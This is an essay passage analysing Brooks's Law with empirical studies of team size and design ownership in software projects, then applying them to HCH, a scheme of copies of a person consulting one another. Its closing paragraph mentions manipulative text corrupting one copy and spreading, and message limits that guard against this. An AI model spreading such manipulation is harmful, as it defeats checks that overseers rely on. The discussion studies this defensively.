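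Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), called McConnell's article a "definitive refutation", which is stronger than McConnell's own conclusion. He proposed replacing the law with a result from the work of Barry Boehm, who had studied 63 software projects, and from a later book by McConnell. According to this result, a manager can shorten the most economical schedule by spending more on staff, but only by about 25% at most.

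Brooks had already cited Boehm's finding in 1995 as confirmation that people and months are not interchangeable. Boehm's formula for the most economical schedule, in months, is 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months. For Brooks's twelve man-months that is 5.7 months. A quarter less is 4.3 months, so by this standard the four-month plan was too short before anything went wrong, as McConnell would have suspected. The formula may not suit such a small task, since Boehm's projects were mostly in aerospace. It also describes how a manager should plan and staff a project, so it does not refute a claim about adding people after the plan has failed.

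### When each person directs AI agents

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applied Brooks's point about communication to teams where everyone directs AI agents. Agents can handle familiar decisions, but a person has to specify the novel ones, check the results and correct mistakes. Liang treated this human work as proportional to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the human work per decision, but they also produce more output that the rest of the team has to integrate with their own.

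The time a team of n people takes is then

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

where E is the number of decisions in the task and c is the human work each one requires. The term βn is the ordinary cost of coordinating with colleagues. In the last term, τ is how much each person produces with agents compared with working alone, and γ is the cost of integrating that output. Each additional person therefore adds β + γτ to everyone's coordination time, so the cost of adding someone rises with the output of the agents.

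Adding a person also saves time, because the team shares the work more widely, but the saving shrinks as the team grows. It is about cE/n² for a team of n. The best team size is the point at which the saving equals the added cost, which gives n = √(cE/(β + γτ)). Liang calculated it for a task of 5,000 decisions:

| Agents | Output per person (τ) | Human work per decision (c) | Coordination cost per added person | Best team size | Time at that size |
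|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| Strong | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
| Frontier | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

Liang called the result the "AI-era Brooks's Law" and predicted that organisations using agents would move towards smaller, more autonomous teams. But most of the fall from 100 people to 18 happens because there is less human work to share. Reducing c to 0.1 while keeping coordination cost at 0.5 would shrink the best team to 32 people, whereas tripling coordination cost without changing c would shrink it only to 58.

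Liang chose the values of c, β, γ and τ for this model and did not observe any teams of these sizes. Liang also left out ramp-up and began with the full team in place, so the model cannot predict what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. Because the coordination term grows with the size of the whole team, the model assumes that everyone must keep up with everyone else. Good interfaces could reduce that need and make the best team size much larger.

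Liang also assumed that the decisions in a task are roughly independent, which is hardly true of design, as the condition codes in the System/360 manual showed. But Liang acknowledged that one high-level specification, the kind Brooks wanted an architect to write, can settle many later decisions, which could greatly reduce the human work.

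## What records of real projects show about team size

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, which offer evidence that simulations cannot about how teams of different sizes perform in practice. Most teams keep their code in a repository, which logs every change, called a commit, with its author and date. Open-source projects, which let anyone read their code, publish these logs, often on the website GitHub. Researchers can therefore count how many people worked on a project in a given week and how much they changed.

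Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich used records of real projects to study how team size affects output, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both described output as proportional to c^β, where c is the number of people. If β is 1, doubling the people doubles the output. If β is above 1, each person produces more in a larger group. If β is between 0 and 1, each person produces less in a larger group, but the group still produces more in total. Adding people reduces total output only if β is below 0.

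### Output growing faster than the team

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, analysed 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window of a project's history, they counted the commits and measured team size as the number of people who had made at least one. Output (commits) grew as team size raised to an exponent that averaged about 4/3, so doubling the team multiplied output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. For the Apache web server the exponent was about 1.5, which gives a factor of 2.8.

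Sornette and colleagues proposed two reasons. First, a commit can prompt further commits, for example when a developer notices a bug in someone else's change and fixes it. Second, a few people make most of the commits in open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Output per head would then rise with group size even if nobody worked faster because of their colleagues. But the second reason does not seem sufficient by itself. If the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, the total output of a group of c developers should grow as c^(1/μ). Sornette and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92 for the Apache server, which gives an exponent of only 1.09.

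They found the effect mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total, and thought the effort of coordinating might weaken it in larger ones. They also acknowledged that the projects in their sample were unusually successful.

A five-day window makes cause and effect hard to separate. In the week before a release, more developers than usual may be active, and each may make more commits than usual. The release would then raise the exponent above 1 even if the developers did nothing to help one another.

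### Output growing more slowly than the team

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found the opposite in 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and 500,000 commits. They selected projects from the 100 most popular on GitHub that had at least a year of activity and more than 50 active developers. They published the commit histories as *From Aristotle to Ringelmann (dataset)* (2015) so others could check the calculations.

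Their definition of a team was much broader. It included everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days, because a developer who had gone longer than that without one had only about a 10% chance of contributing again. They measured output mainly by totalling edit distance over seven days. Edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or change to turn the old version of the code into the new one.

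*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019), a revision of a 2016 reply by two of the 2014 authors, reports the size of the effect. When the team doubled, each developer active in a given week made 15% fewer commits and changed 22% fewer characters. Averaged over the whole team, including developers who did nothing that week, the falls were 41% and 45%. With a 45% fall per person, doubling the team raises total output by only about 10%. Psychologists call this kind of decline the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who described it in 1913.

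Individual projects varied widely around these averages. Team size accounted for only 16% of the variation in commits per active developer and 8% of the variation in characters, so Scholtes and colleagues warned that these results did not allow reliable predictions.

*Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019) looks for a cause of the decline in productivity as teams grow by linking developers who edited each other's code. Productivity tended to fall more steeply in projects where the number of links per developer grew quickly with team size. The paper takes this as evidence that the growing effort of coordination was one cause of the decline. That fits Brooks's argument about communication overhead, although the links are only a rough measure of communication, since developers can edit the same file without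 speaking or talk without editing each other's code.

Project age is another possible cause of the fall in output per person. Scholtes and colleagues fitted one line to each project's whole history, and successful projects usually gain contributors as they get older. A mature program may need fewer and more careful changes than a new one, so output per person could fall over the years even if the extra people did not get in each other's way.

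### How a definition can reverse the result

Maillart and Sornette replied that the two groups had studied different populations. Of their own 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, a size Scholtes and colleagues had excluded. They concluded that their result held for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite result might hold for larger projects. They also thought averages were misleading when a few people do most of the work.

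The groups also disagreed about counting commits. Scholtes and colleagues objected that n active developers must have made at least n commits, so the total has to grow at least in proportion to the team. Maillart and Sornette answered with an example in which the most active developer makes 10 commits, the second makes 10/√2, the third 10/√3, and so on. Five developers then make 32 commits in total and 25 developers make 86, only 2.7 times as many.

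They were right that the total can grow more slowly than the team. But in their example the hundredth developer makes one commit, and each additional developer must also make at least one to count as active, so from that point the total grows by at least one commit per person. The objection therefore has some force in a five-day window, when many people may make only one commit.

The definition of a team can reverse the result by itself. Suppose that a project has 10 contributors in its first year and 40 in its second, and that in each year half the weeks are quiet and half are busy:

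| Week | People active that week | Contributors in the past 295 days | Commits | Commits per active person | Commits per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, quiet | 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Year 1, busy | 4 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Year 2, quiet | 4 | 40 | 12 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Year 2, busy | 8 | 40 | 32 | 4 | 0.8 |

Correct calculations can show productivity rising or falling with team size, depending on whom the researcher counts. If the researcher counts only active people, each makes two commits when two people are active, three when four are active and four when eight are active, so productivity rises. If the researcher instead counts everyone from the past 295 days, productivity falls, from an average of 0.8 commits per person in the first year to 0.55 in the second.

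Changing the measure of output can have the same effect. If each commit changes 100 characters when four people are active but only 50 when eight are, a rise from three to four commits per active person is a fall from 300 to 200 characters per active person. In the actual dispute, the measure probably mattered less than the definition of a team, since Scholtes and colleagues found a decline whether they counted commits or characters.

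### A more balanced sample

In *Big Data = Big Insights*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) used a better sample to try to explain the disagreement. All three people who wrote the 2016 study were in the group, so this was not an independent check.

The researchers started with a database of more than 125 million GitHub repositories. They removed those with a single developer or little activity, copies of other repositories, and some popular ones unrelated to software development, which left about 1.8 million, or 1.4%. Most of these had very small teams, so the researchers sampled separately from ten bands of team size, the smallest with 2 to 4 people and the largest with 872 to 1,711. The final sample had 201 projects, more than 100,000 developers and over 3 million commits.

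The researchers defined a team as everyone who changed code within a 42-week window, and measured output over the same window in eight ways, including commits, characters and the number of functions. On every measure, larger teams produced less per person. The coefficients imply that doubling a team's size reduces output per person by 13% to 21%. Team size alone explained at most 11% of the variation in output per person.

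They then took account of how many colleagues' code each developer edited, and what share of the developer's edits were to other people's code. For most measures this explained nearly half of the variation, and the estimated loss in output per developer from doubling the team rose to between 22% and 30%. Even so, the doubled team would produce 40% to 56% more in total. The larger loss assumes that developers in the doubled team edit no more colleagues' code than before, but they usually do, so the earlier estimate of 13% to 21% is closer to what a manager would see.

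Developers produced less when more of their edits were to other people's code. This fits Parnas's case for information hiding. Developers who edited code from more colleagues produced more, but that may mean little, because anyone who changes a lot of code is likely to touch the work of many people.

Gote and colleagues used this last pattern to explain the opposite findings as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the combined data. Suppose that in projects where developers edit the code of two colleagues, output per person is 10 in a team of four and 9 in a team of eight. In projects where they edit the code of five colleagues, it is 14 in a team of eight and 12 in a team of sixteen. Productivity falls with size in both kinds of project. But a researcher who combines them gets 10 for teams of four, 11.5 for teams of eight and 12 for teams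 of sixteen, and concludes that larger teams are more productive.

They thought this was most likely to mislead researchers who sampled mainly small projects, because the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits rises with team size up to about 50 people and then levels off. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a conjecture and did not test it on the projects from 2014.

### Exchanging methods

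If the choice of projects caused the disagreement, both methods should give similar answers for the same projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to both sets of projects:

| Method | Projects | Output per person rises with team size | Output per person falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 147 | 1 |
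| Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 55 | 3 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 29 | 130 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 0 | 58 |

The choice of projects made some difference, but much less than the choice of method. This seriously weakens the explanation both groups had favoured, that one had studied small projects and the other large ones.

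Gut and Goldman also found a likely source of bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had calculated an exponent for each 250-day period and averaged the results for each project. Gut and Goldman could reproduce these averages only by discarding every period in which the exponent did not differ significantly from zero at the 1% level. An exponent near zero means that extra developers added hardly any output, so this filter removed the periods least favourable to the 2014 conclusion. Without the filter, the average exponent fell by 15%, and the number of projects with falling productivity rose from 4 to 30 out of 206. They also learned from Maillart that the 2014 measure of output was the number of files changed in each commit, not the number of commits.

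The method Scholtes and colleagues used was sensitive to data from the start of a project. Developers often begin on GitHub by uploading code they have already written elsewhere. A very small team then appears to have an enormous output, which makes every later and larger team look unproductive. When Gut and Goldman left out each project's first 330 days, the number of projects with rising productivity went from 29 to 76, out of a little over 200. They thought uploads of existing code probably explained the change, but they did not identify the uploads.

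These corrections explain only part of the disagreement. In Gut and Goldman's reproduction of the original studies, the shares of projects with rising productivity differed by 99 percentage points. After they corrected both methods and applied them to all the projects, the gap was still 49 points. They did not test how the length of the window that defines a team affects the result. As the invented project above shows, the difference between a 5-day window and a 295-day window could account for much of the remaining gap.

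Some other evidence suggests that small teams are different. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, though the effect was weaker in teams of more than ten. Murić and colleagues also calculated an "effective" team size, which is lower when a few people do most of the work. For a team of four where one person does 85% of the work and the others do 5% each, it is about 1.8. Productivity was higher when the effective size was lower, which Gut and Goldman compare to Brooks's surgical team. But someone can do most of the work without making most of the design decisions, so this is weak evidence of who designed the software.

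### Repeating the analysis with different tools

Researchers who agree on a method still need a program to extract the data, and these programs differ. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the central part of Gote and colleagues' analysis with four such programs. They used only ten of the 201 projects because of the computing time.

The programs gave conflicting results on some basic facts. GrimoireLab collected commits from every branch, or parallel version, of a project's code, while the others used a single branch. GrimoireLab showed activity on the database system PostgreSQL at its highest in the most recent period, but the other three showed a decline.

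The results from all four programs nevertheless showed lower output per person in larger teams, whether output was measured in commits, functions or Halstead effort, which estimates the work of writing code from the number and variety of its symbols. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, at least for these ten projects and this definition of a team.

The size of the effect is much less certain. When output is measured by Halstead effort, the original data for the same ten projects imply that doubling the team cuts output per person by 22%, so the team produces 57% more in total. The newly extracted data imply that output per person falls by 51% to 57%, so the doubled team produces slightly less in total than the smaller team. When output is measured by commits, the old and new estimates are close.

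The choice of program can't be the main reason for this difference, because git2net, the one of the four that Gote and colleagues had used, also gave a loss of more than half. Hoess and colleagues had to reconstruct missing parts of the original data-processing code, with help from one of its authors, and this may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the available data do not show whether doubling a team increases its total output by half or slightly reduces it, assuming Halstead effort is the right measure of output.

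### Projects inside companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where people can come and go as they like. In a company, a manager decides who joins. Companies may also keep better records of what they asked for and when it was due, but they rarely publish them.

One exception is a collection of industrial project data held by the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group. Gut and Goldman summarise an analysis of it by Lavazza and colleagues, who measured output in function points, a count of what the software does for its users. They discarded more than half of the data because its quality varied so much. In most of what remained, they could not tell whether larger scale made development more or less efficient. They found that larger scale helped in projects written in Java or Visual Basic and in some kinds of enhancement work, but hurt in projects written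 in PL/I. This is only indirect evidence about adding people, because a larger project does not always have a larger team.

Reviews of the wider literature weakly support Brooks. According to Gut and Goldman, Chapetta and Travassos examined 121 publications and found that team size had a slightly adverse effect on productivity. Duarte examined 99 and found a moderately adverse effect.

### Late projects and coherent designs

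The repository studies test Brooks's law only indirectly, because they don't separate out projects that were already late. Many open-source projects have no fixed deadline and no manager who could respond to a delay by hiring. Even if a doubled team eventually produces 40% more in total, the newcomers may slow it down at first, as they did in Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulations. A 42-week window is too long to show that initial slowdown.

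A direct test of Brooks's Law would compare late projects that added people with similar late projects that did not. It would also need a realistic estimate of how much work remained in each project, and McConnell thought most managers lacked one.

None of these studies measures conceptual integrity either. A commit log records how much people changed, but not whether the parts of the program follow one set of ideas. Maillart and Sornette pointed out that changing a single character can fix a serious security flaw, and a small change that makes two parts of a design agree can also be important. Gote and colleagues counted simplifying code as output, as well as adding to it. This is fairer to people who tidy up, but it also means that a team can score well by repairing its own incoherence. In the calendar program, the developers of repeating events and reminders might each rewrite their module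 twice because they disagreed about what a weekly meeting was. Under most of the measures in these studies, those rewrites would count as productive work.

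## Who holds the design in large software projects

If Brooks was right, coherent large systems should each have been designed by one person or very few. To find out who decided what a system should be, researchers have to ask the people involved or read what they wrote to each other.

### One or two people in charge

Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). The systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more, according to Johnson in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page of quotations from the study.

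On many of the projects, one or two people, usually senior system engineers, took the main responsibility for the design. On about a third of the 17 projects, one of these people had "remarkable control over project direction and outcome". In some cases, people said this designer had "saved" the system.

These designers stood out because they understood the application domain, the field in which the customer would use the system, much better than most of their colleagues did. For an air-defence system, that would include how its operators work and what they have to decide. Designers needed realistic accounts of how people would use the system, but customers too rarely passed these on. The study quotes one person as saying that someone had to "spend a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head".

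This supports a weaker claim than Brooks's. One or two people often lead the design of a very large system, but on about two-thirds of these projects nobody had such remarkable control. The figure describes only how much control one person had. Evidence that systems with a dominant designer turned out more coherent than the others would support Brooks more. People looking back on a difficult project may also give one colleague too much credit.

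Johnson's conclusion that new hires can never replace senior designers is too strong, since the senior designers must once have learned the domain themselves. But if that took them years of expensive projects, a newcomer with a good specification would still lack much of what made the senior designers useful.

### The group that ran Apache

The Apache web server looks like a counterexample to Brooks, because volunteers who rarely met built it by email and settled their disagreements by voting. By 2000 Apache ran more than half of the roughly seven million websites in one survey. *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) reconstructs how the volunteers built it from the project's emails, code changes and problem reports. Fielding, a core team member from the start, drafted the description of how the team worked, and other core members checked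 it, so this part of the study is an insiders' account.

Of the 388 people who contributed code, the most active 15 made 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the added lines. The others made a larger share of the fixes for reported problems, but the same 15 still made 66% of them. About 3,060 people sent in problem reports.

The Apache Group, which guided the project, started with eight members and had 12 for most of the period. Every member could vote on whether to include a change. New members had usually contributed for more than six months before the existing members voted them in. Only four to six members were active in a typical week.

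One person did supply an important part of Apache's design. The project began in February 1995 as a collection of fixes to an existing server program. In July the group replaced that code with a new architecture by Robert Thau, then moved the existing features into it. The volunteers did not arrive at this architecture by voting on it piece by piece. "Architecture" here seems to mean the program's internal structure, whereas Brooks used the word for what users see.

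Mockus and colleagues found that in 40 of the 42 most frequently changed files, at least two people had each made more than 10% of the changes, and in 20 of them at least four had. They had expected each developer to look after a separate part of the code to avoid conflicting changes. They inferred instead that the core developers trusted one another and knew in some detail what the others were doing, and thought this need for mutual knowledge would limit such a group to 10 or 15 people.

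Keeping up took a lot of reading. The developers' mailing list carried nearly 50,000 messages in a little over four years, or about 30 a day. All the core developers were also responsible for reviewing code changes, which arrived at about six a day.

Apache is evidence that a design doesn't strictly need one mind, since a dozen people shared control of a successful program. It fits Brooks's allowance for a few "agreeing resonant minds" fairly well, if a dozen counts as a few. It gives little reason to think a designer with a bounded context could succeed, because each member of the group was supposed to follow the whole core of the server. That core was also small, and other people separately distributed well over 100 optional modules, many of them longer than the core.

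The share of code written by the top 15 developers is weak evidence of who designed the program, since Brooks's architects might write no code at all. In *The FreeBSD Project*, Dinh-Trong and Bieman repeated the Apache study on an operating system and found that fewer developers controlled the code than in Apache, and that they wrote a smaller share of it.

### Handing whole modules to others

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb later added Mozilla, a web browser project supported by Netscape. AcaWiki's summary of their 2002 paper, *Two case studies of open source software development*, describes Mozilla as much larger than Apache, with more of the coordination methods of industrial projects. The researchers revised their hypothesis accordingly. Dinh-Trong and Bieman quote the new version, in which the limit of 10 to 15 people applies only to a core group that coordinates informally. A larger group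 needs other mechanisms, such as explicit processes, required inspections, or owners for parts of the code.

Mozilla's central staff delegated each module to an owner with detailed knowledge of that area, who reviewed all changes to it, according to Mozilla's description of the role. Nobody could add code to a module without approval from its owner or a "peer" the owner had named. The staff had no elaborate rules for how owners should manage their modules. If a module worked and the community was generally happy, Mozilla left the owner alone.

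This arrangement lets the people at the top run a large project without reading most of its code. It resembles the system of sub-architects that Brooks accepted in 1995. But an owner's approval covers only one module, so two owners could each approve sensible changes that contradicted each other. Mozilla's rules show how the staff delegated the details, but not who, if anyone, kept the modules consistent.

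The history of Linux suggests why someone should watch the connections between modules. Dinh-Trong and Bieman describe a study by Schach and colleagues of 365 versions of the Linux kernel. The kernel's size grew linearly, while the number of "common couplings", places where modules depend on the same shared data, grew exponentially. The growth in couplings suggested that Linux would become hard to maintain unless somebody restructured it. More than twenty years later Linux is still very widely used, so either its developers dealt with the couplings or the couplings did less harm than the study implied.

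### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program's design exists mainly in its programmers' understanding, and that documents are a secondary product. He thought a design could not be written down completely. If it could, it would matter much less who held it, because an architect could finish the specification and leave, and anyone could consult the text.

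He called this understanding a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the activity the program supports, and why that part is the way it is. When someone requests a new feature, the programmer can also see which existing features resemble it, and so where it belongs.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the full code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, even though the existing structure could already support the extensions and the documentation discussed at length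 how to do this. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within that structure.

Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

Naur also argued more generally that fitting a new feature into a program requires seeing how it resembles what is already there. He thought people could not reduce such resemblances to rules, just as they could not for the resemblance between two faces. Adding rules for applying the rules would not help, because those would need rules of their own, and so on. He concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", so new programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory.

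In their reappraisal of Naur's paper, Barn and Clark accept his view and call for new tools to support theory building. But Naur's own example suggests a good reply to that view. Someone had already written down the facilities that group B overlooked, so words could describe them. Group A then explained the better solutions, presumably also in words. Group B mainly needed somebody to point out the relevant part of the design at the right moment.

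Naur could answer that no document contains the skill of recognising the relevant part, and he may be right. But group A used this skill by reviewing proposals, without having to write the new compiler itself or teach group B everything it knew, and Naur says the arrangement worked.

Naur's argument about rules also proves less than he wanted. It shows that a document needs a competent reader, since no text can apply itself, but not that a competent reader with a good document will fail. Naur called rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", but he softened this almost at once, warning that an attempt would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original. A different theory could still be coherent, provided the new programmers changed the code wherever it didn't fit that theory.

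A fresh copy in HCH starts roughly where group B did, with a text and no memory of having written it. Naur's evidence suggests it would do much better if it could send its proposal to someone who knew the structure well. A separate problem is whether any copy could learn the structure that well in a few minutes.

### Attempts to measure coherence

None of these studies checked whether the systems were coherent. People use Apache because it works, but a program can work well and still be confusing.

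Perez De Rosso and Jackson (2013), in *What's Wrong with Git?*, made one of the more careful attempts to judge a system's conceptual integrity. Git is a program that records the history of a set of files, so that programmers can recover old versions and combine their work. The two researchers took three principles from Brooks and applied them to Git's concepts, meaning the ideas a user has to understand in order to use it:

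- **Orthogonality:** each function should be independent of the others. Git has a "staging area", which holds the versions of files that the user has chosen to save next. A programmer can stage a bug fix, go on editing the same file, and save only the fix. But if the programmer then decides to undo the save, the command may wipe out the later edits as well.
- **Propriety:** a product should have only the functions essential to its purpose. Perez De Rosso and Jackson thought most users did not need the staging area, yet it complicates the ordinary act of saving a file.
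- **Generality:** a single function should be usable in many ways. Git lets programmers keep several branches of their work, but it has only one set of working files for all of them. Unfinished changes can therefore prevent a programmer from switching branches.

They also considered consistency as a criterion but left it out because they regarded it as mostly a matter of the user interface. Brooks would probably have kept it, since his worry about the condition codes in the System/360 manual was about consistency. Git would also have done badly on consistency, since its command for saving files behaves completely differently when the user names the files.

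The analysis gives no score, so an expert has to judge whether a function is essential, and some Git enthusiasts defend the staging area. Perez De Rosso and Jackson covered only part of Git, said their account of its concepts probably contained errors, and treated the benefit of a better design as a hypothesis to test.

De Rosso and Jackson built Gitless, a simplified version of Git, to test their analysis of Git's design. Their second analysis, *Purposes, concepts, misfits, and a redesign of git* (2016), explained Git's difficulties as "misfits", cases where a concept fails to serve its purpose. They also analysed 2,400 questions about Git from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help, according to The Morning Paper's *Purposes, concepts, misfits, and a redesign of Git* (2016). They then asked Git users to try Gitless. The participants found it more satisfying and less frustrating,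 but It Will Never Work in Theory's *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git* (2016) reports no big difference in efficiency, difficulty or confusion. De Rosso and Jackson suggested that the participants' long practice with Git may have hidden some of the benefit. That is plausible, but there is still little evidence that better concepts make people work better.

Other researchers have measured something easier, the share of each component written by its top contributor. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found that this share was related to a component's faults in Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox. *Code ownership in open source software* reports that such results do not carry over to open-source projects. At best, fewer than half of the projects in that study had a significant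 correlation, and a module's size mattered much more than who owned it. In any case, a component with one author and no faults can still be inconsistent with the component next to it.

The Git analysis examined the finished product and did not trace who made each decision, so it cannot show whether too many designers caused the flaws. A better test would apply the same criteria to many systems with different numbers of architects, using judges who don't know how many each system had. Git is very popular despite serious conceptual flaws, so Apache's popularity does not prove that its design is coherent.

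### Holding details and holding principles

An architect could hold a design by knowing every command, option and exception that users will meet, or by knowing the principles that most of them follow from and looking up the rest.

Suppose the architect of the calendar program decides that each meeting in a series is a separate occasion that follows the series settings until the user changes it. Canceling one week's meeting then removes its reminder, and moving the meeting to Thursday moves the reminder with it. Changing the reminder for the whole series changes it for every meeting except those whose reminders the user has already altered. An architect who remembers the principle can work out all of these answers without having read them.

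The principle does not settle whether reminders appear ten minutes before a meeting or fifteen, or whether a command takes the date before the title. Small decisions like these still have to match across the system. Someone can write them down as conventions, but then the designers of each part have to notice that a convention applies and find it.

Naur would add that knowing a principle includes seeing where it applies. Someone who understands Newton's mechanics can state that force equals mass times acceleration and can also see that the law applies to both a pendulum and a planet. Group B had a written account of the compiler's structure and could presumably have repeated parts of it, but did not see where it applied.

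The cases suggest that an architect needs to know more than a statement of principles but much less than every detail. The leading designers in the 1988 study stood out because they understood the system's purpose, and on a project with hundreds of staff they can hardly have known the whole system. The builders of Reims kept to a general plan. Group A could judge a proposal quickly because its members understood how the compiler worked, and they could look up particulars in the code. Apache comes closest to a case where designers had to know the details, but there a dozen people shared a fairly small program and changed one another's files. Mozilla's staff left the details to module owners, though it is unclear how coherent the result was.

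These cases are not a random sample. Mockus and colleagues studied Apache because it was successful, and Dinh-Trong and Bieman picked FreeBSD partly for the same reason. Naur used examples from his own experience or from people he knew. Perez De Rosso and Jackson chose Git partly because they already thought it too complicated. Failed projects may also have had dominant designers. Mockus and colleagues expected an open-source project with a strong core group to fail if it never attracted enough other people to find and fix its defects.

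In each case, the people who held the design had also spent a long time with it. Apache's members had usually contributed for at least six months before they could vote, and group A had written the compiler it was defending. They may have needed only the principles by the time they were making decisions, but they had learned to apply those principles by working through many details.

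## How much of a design the root of HCH can hold

The designers in these cases had months or years to learn their systems, while a root node with a bounded context has minutes but can call on any number of copies. Whether the copies can make up for the lack of time depends mostly on how much information has to pass through the root.

### Few links and one busy node

Suppose each node consults ten copies and the tree has three levels below the root. The tree then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes and 1,110 links, since every node except the root has one link to the node above it. A team of 1,111 people has 616,605 pairs who might need to talk. By Brooks's way of counting, HCH removes nearly all the communication overhead, and no node deals with more than eleven others.

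The drawback is that two nodes in different branches can agree on something only through a node above both of them. If they are in different main branches, meaning the ten that start just below the root, that node must be the root. This is true of 554,445 pairs, or 90% of the total. Most of these pairs will have nothing to settle, but if one pair in a thousand does, and those pairs are spread evenly over the tree, the root has about 550 matters to deal with in a few minutes.

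Messages can also get lost. In the earlier example of the slow overlay function, six nodes in a row had to pass on the news before it reached the copy working on the supervisor. If each node passes it on nine times out of ten, the news arrives about half the time.

A user called Vaniver pointed out another problem in the comments on Christiano's post about HCH. Because communication runs mainly up and down the tree, copies working on a mathematical proof might prove the same minor result thousands of times in different branches. This only wastes effort, since a result that two copies have proved is still true. Duplication is more harmful in design, because two branches that each have to decide how to write a date may choose different formats, even if both choices are sensible.

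### Ten parts and 3,000 words

This example uses invented numbers. The root has to design a calendar program with ten parts, and it may read at most 3,000 words. Summarising a part takes 200 words, and describing an interface between two parts takes 60. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so if every pair interacts, the root needs 2,000 words of summaries and 2,700 words of interfaces. The total is 4,700 words, which is 1,700 over the limit. Under these assumptions, the root could take in a system of at most seven parts.

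The obvious remedy is to group the parts into clusters and put one copy in charge of each:

- **Scheduling:** repeating events, reminders, time zones and public holidays
- **Sharing:** invitations, guests' replies and shared calendars
- **Access:** search, printing and a version for phones

The root now reads three 200-word summaries and three 60-word descriptions of how each cluster interacts with the others. The total is 780 words, about a quarter of the root's allowance.

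But grouping the parts has not removed any interfaces. Twelve of the 45 are now inside clusters, where the copies in charge can easily handle them. The other 33 run between clusters, and the root sees 180 words about them instead of 1,980. The description of how scheduling and sharing fit together covers 12 of these 33, with five words for each. It might include the fact that the sharing parts always look up meetings by date, but it would probably leave out what happens to guests' replies when the organiser moves one meeting in a series to another day.

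With ten parts the root could still read all 33 interfaces in full:

| What the root reads | Words |
|---|---|
| Ten summaries and 45 interfaces | 4,700 |
| Three cluster summaries and 33 interfaces between clusters | 2,580 |
| Three cluster summaries and three short descriptions | 780 |
| Ten summaries and ten interfaces, if only ten pairs interact | 2,600 |
| Ten summaries, five 60-word rules and five interfaces the rules do not settle | 2,600 |

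This does not work for much larger systems, because the number of possible interfaces grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Twenty parts have 190 possible interfaces, which would take 11,400 words to describe.

The root loses nothing if few parts interact, because it can read all ten summaries and up to 16 interfaces without grouping the parts. Grouping them into clusters also loses nothing if parts interact only within their own cluster, or if just one interface joins each pair of clusters. To choose such clusters, the root needs to know which parts interact but not how. A list of 45 pairs with "yes" or "no" beside each would take perhaps 300 words. But nobody can fill in that list reliably until somebody has done some of the design. For example, a copy may find out that reminders depend on time zones only when it tries to work out when to send one.

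The root also loses nothing if a few rules settle many interfaces. For example, the earlier principle that each meeting in a series is a separate occasion largely settles how repeating events work with reminders, invitations, replies, search and printing. If five such rules settle 40 of the 45 interfaces, a root that has read them can work out any of the 40 when a copy asks, without holding the details of each.

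The size of a part therefore matters much less to the root than how much of its behavior the other parts depend on. The root needs to hold only a sentence about a part with a million lines of code if that sentence covers everything the rest of the system relies on. Even a tiny part can take up a lot of room if everything else depends on exactly what it does.

The limit of 3,000 words is arbitrary. In the comments on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth noted that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. Limits on reading add more schemes to the family. Some of these limits are very strict for security reasons, since a misleading or manipulative text might corrupt one copy, which could then pass it on to others. If a copy can only receive one of a fairly small set of messages, people have some hope of checking in advance how it would respond to them. A set that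 small might allow about ten words of ordinary English at a time.

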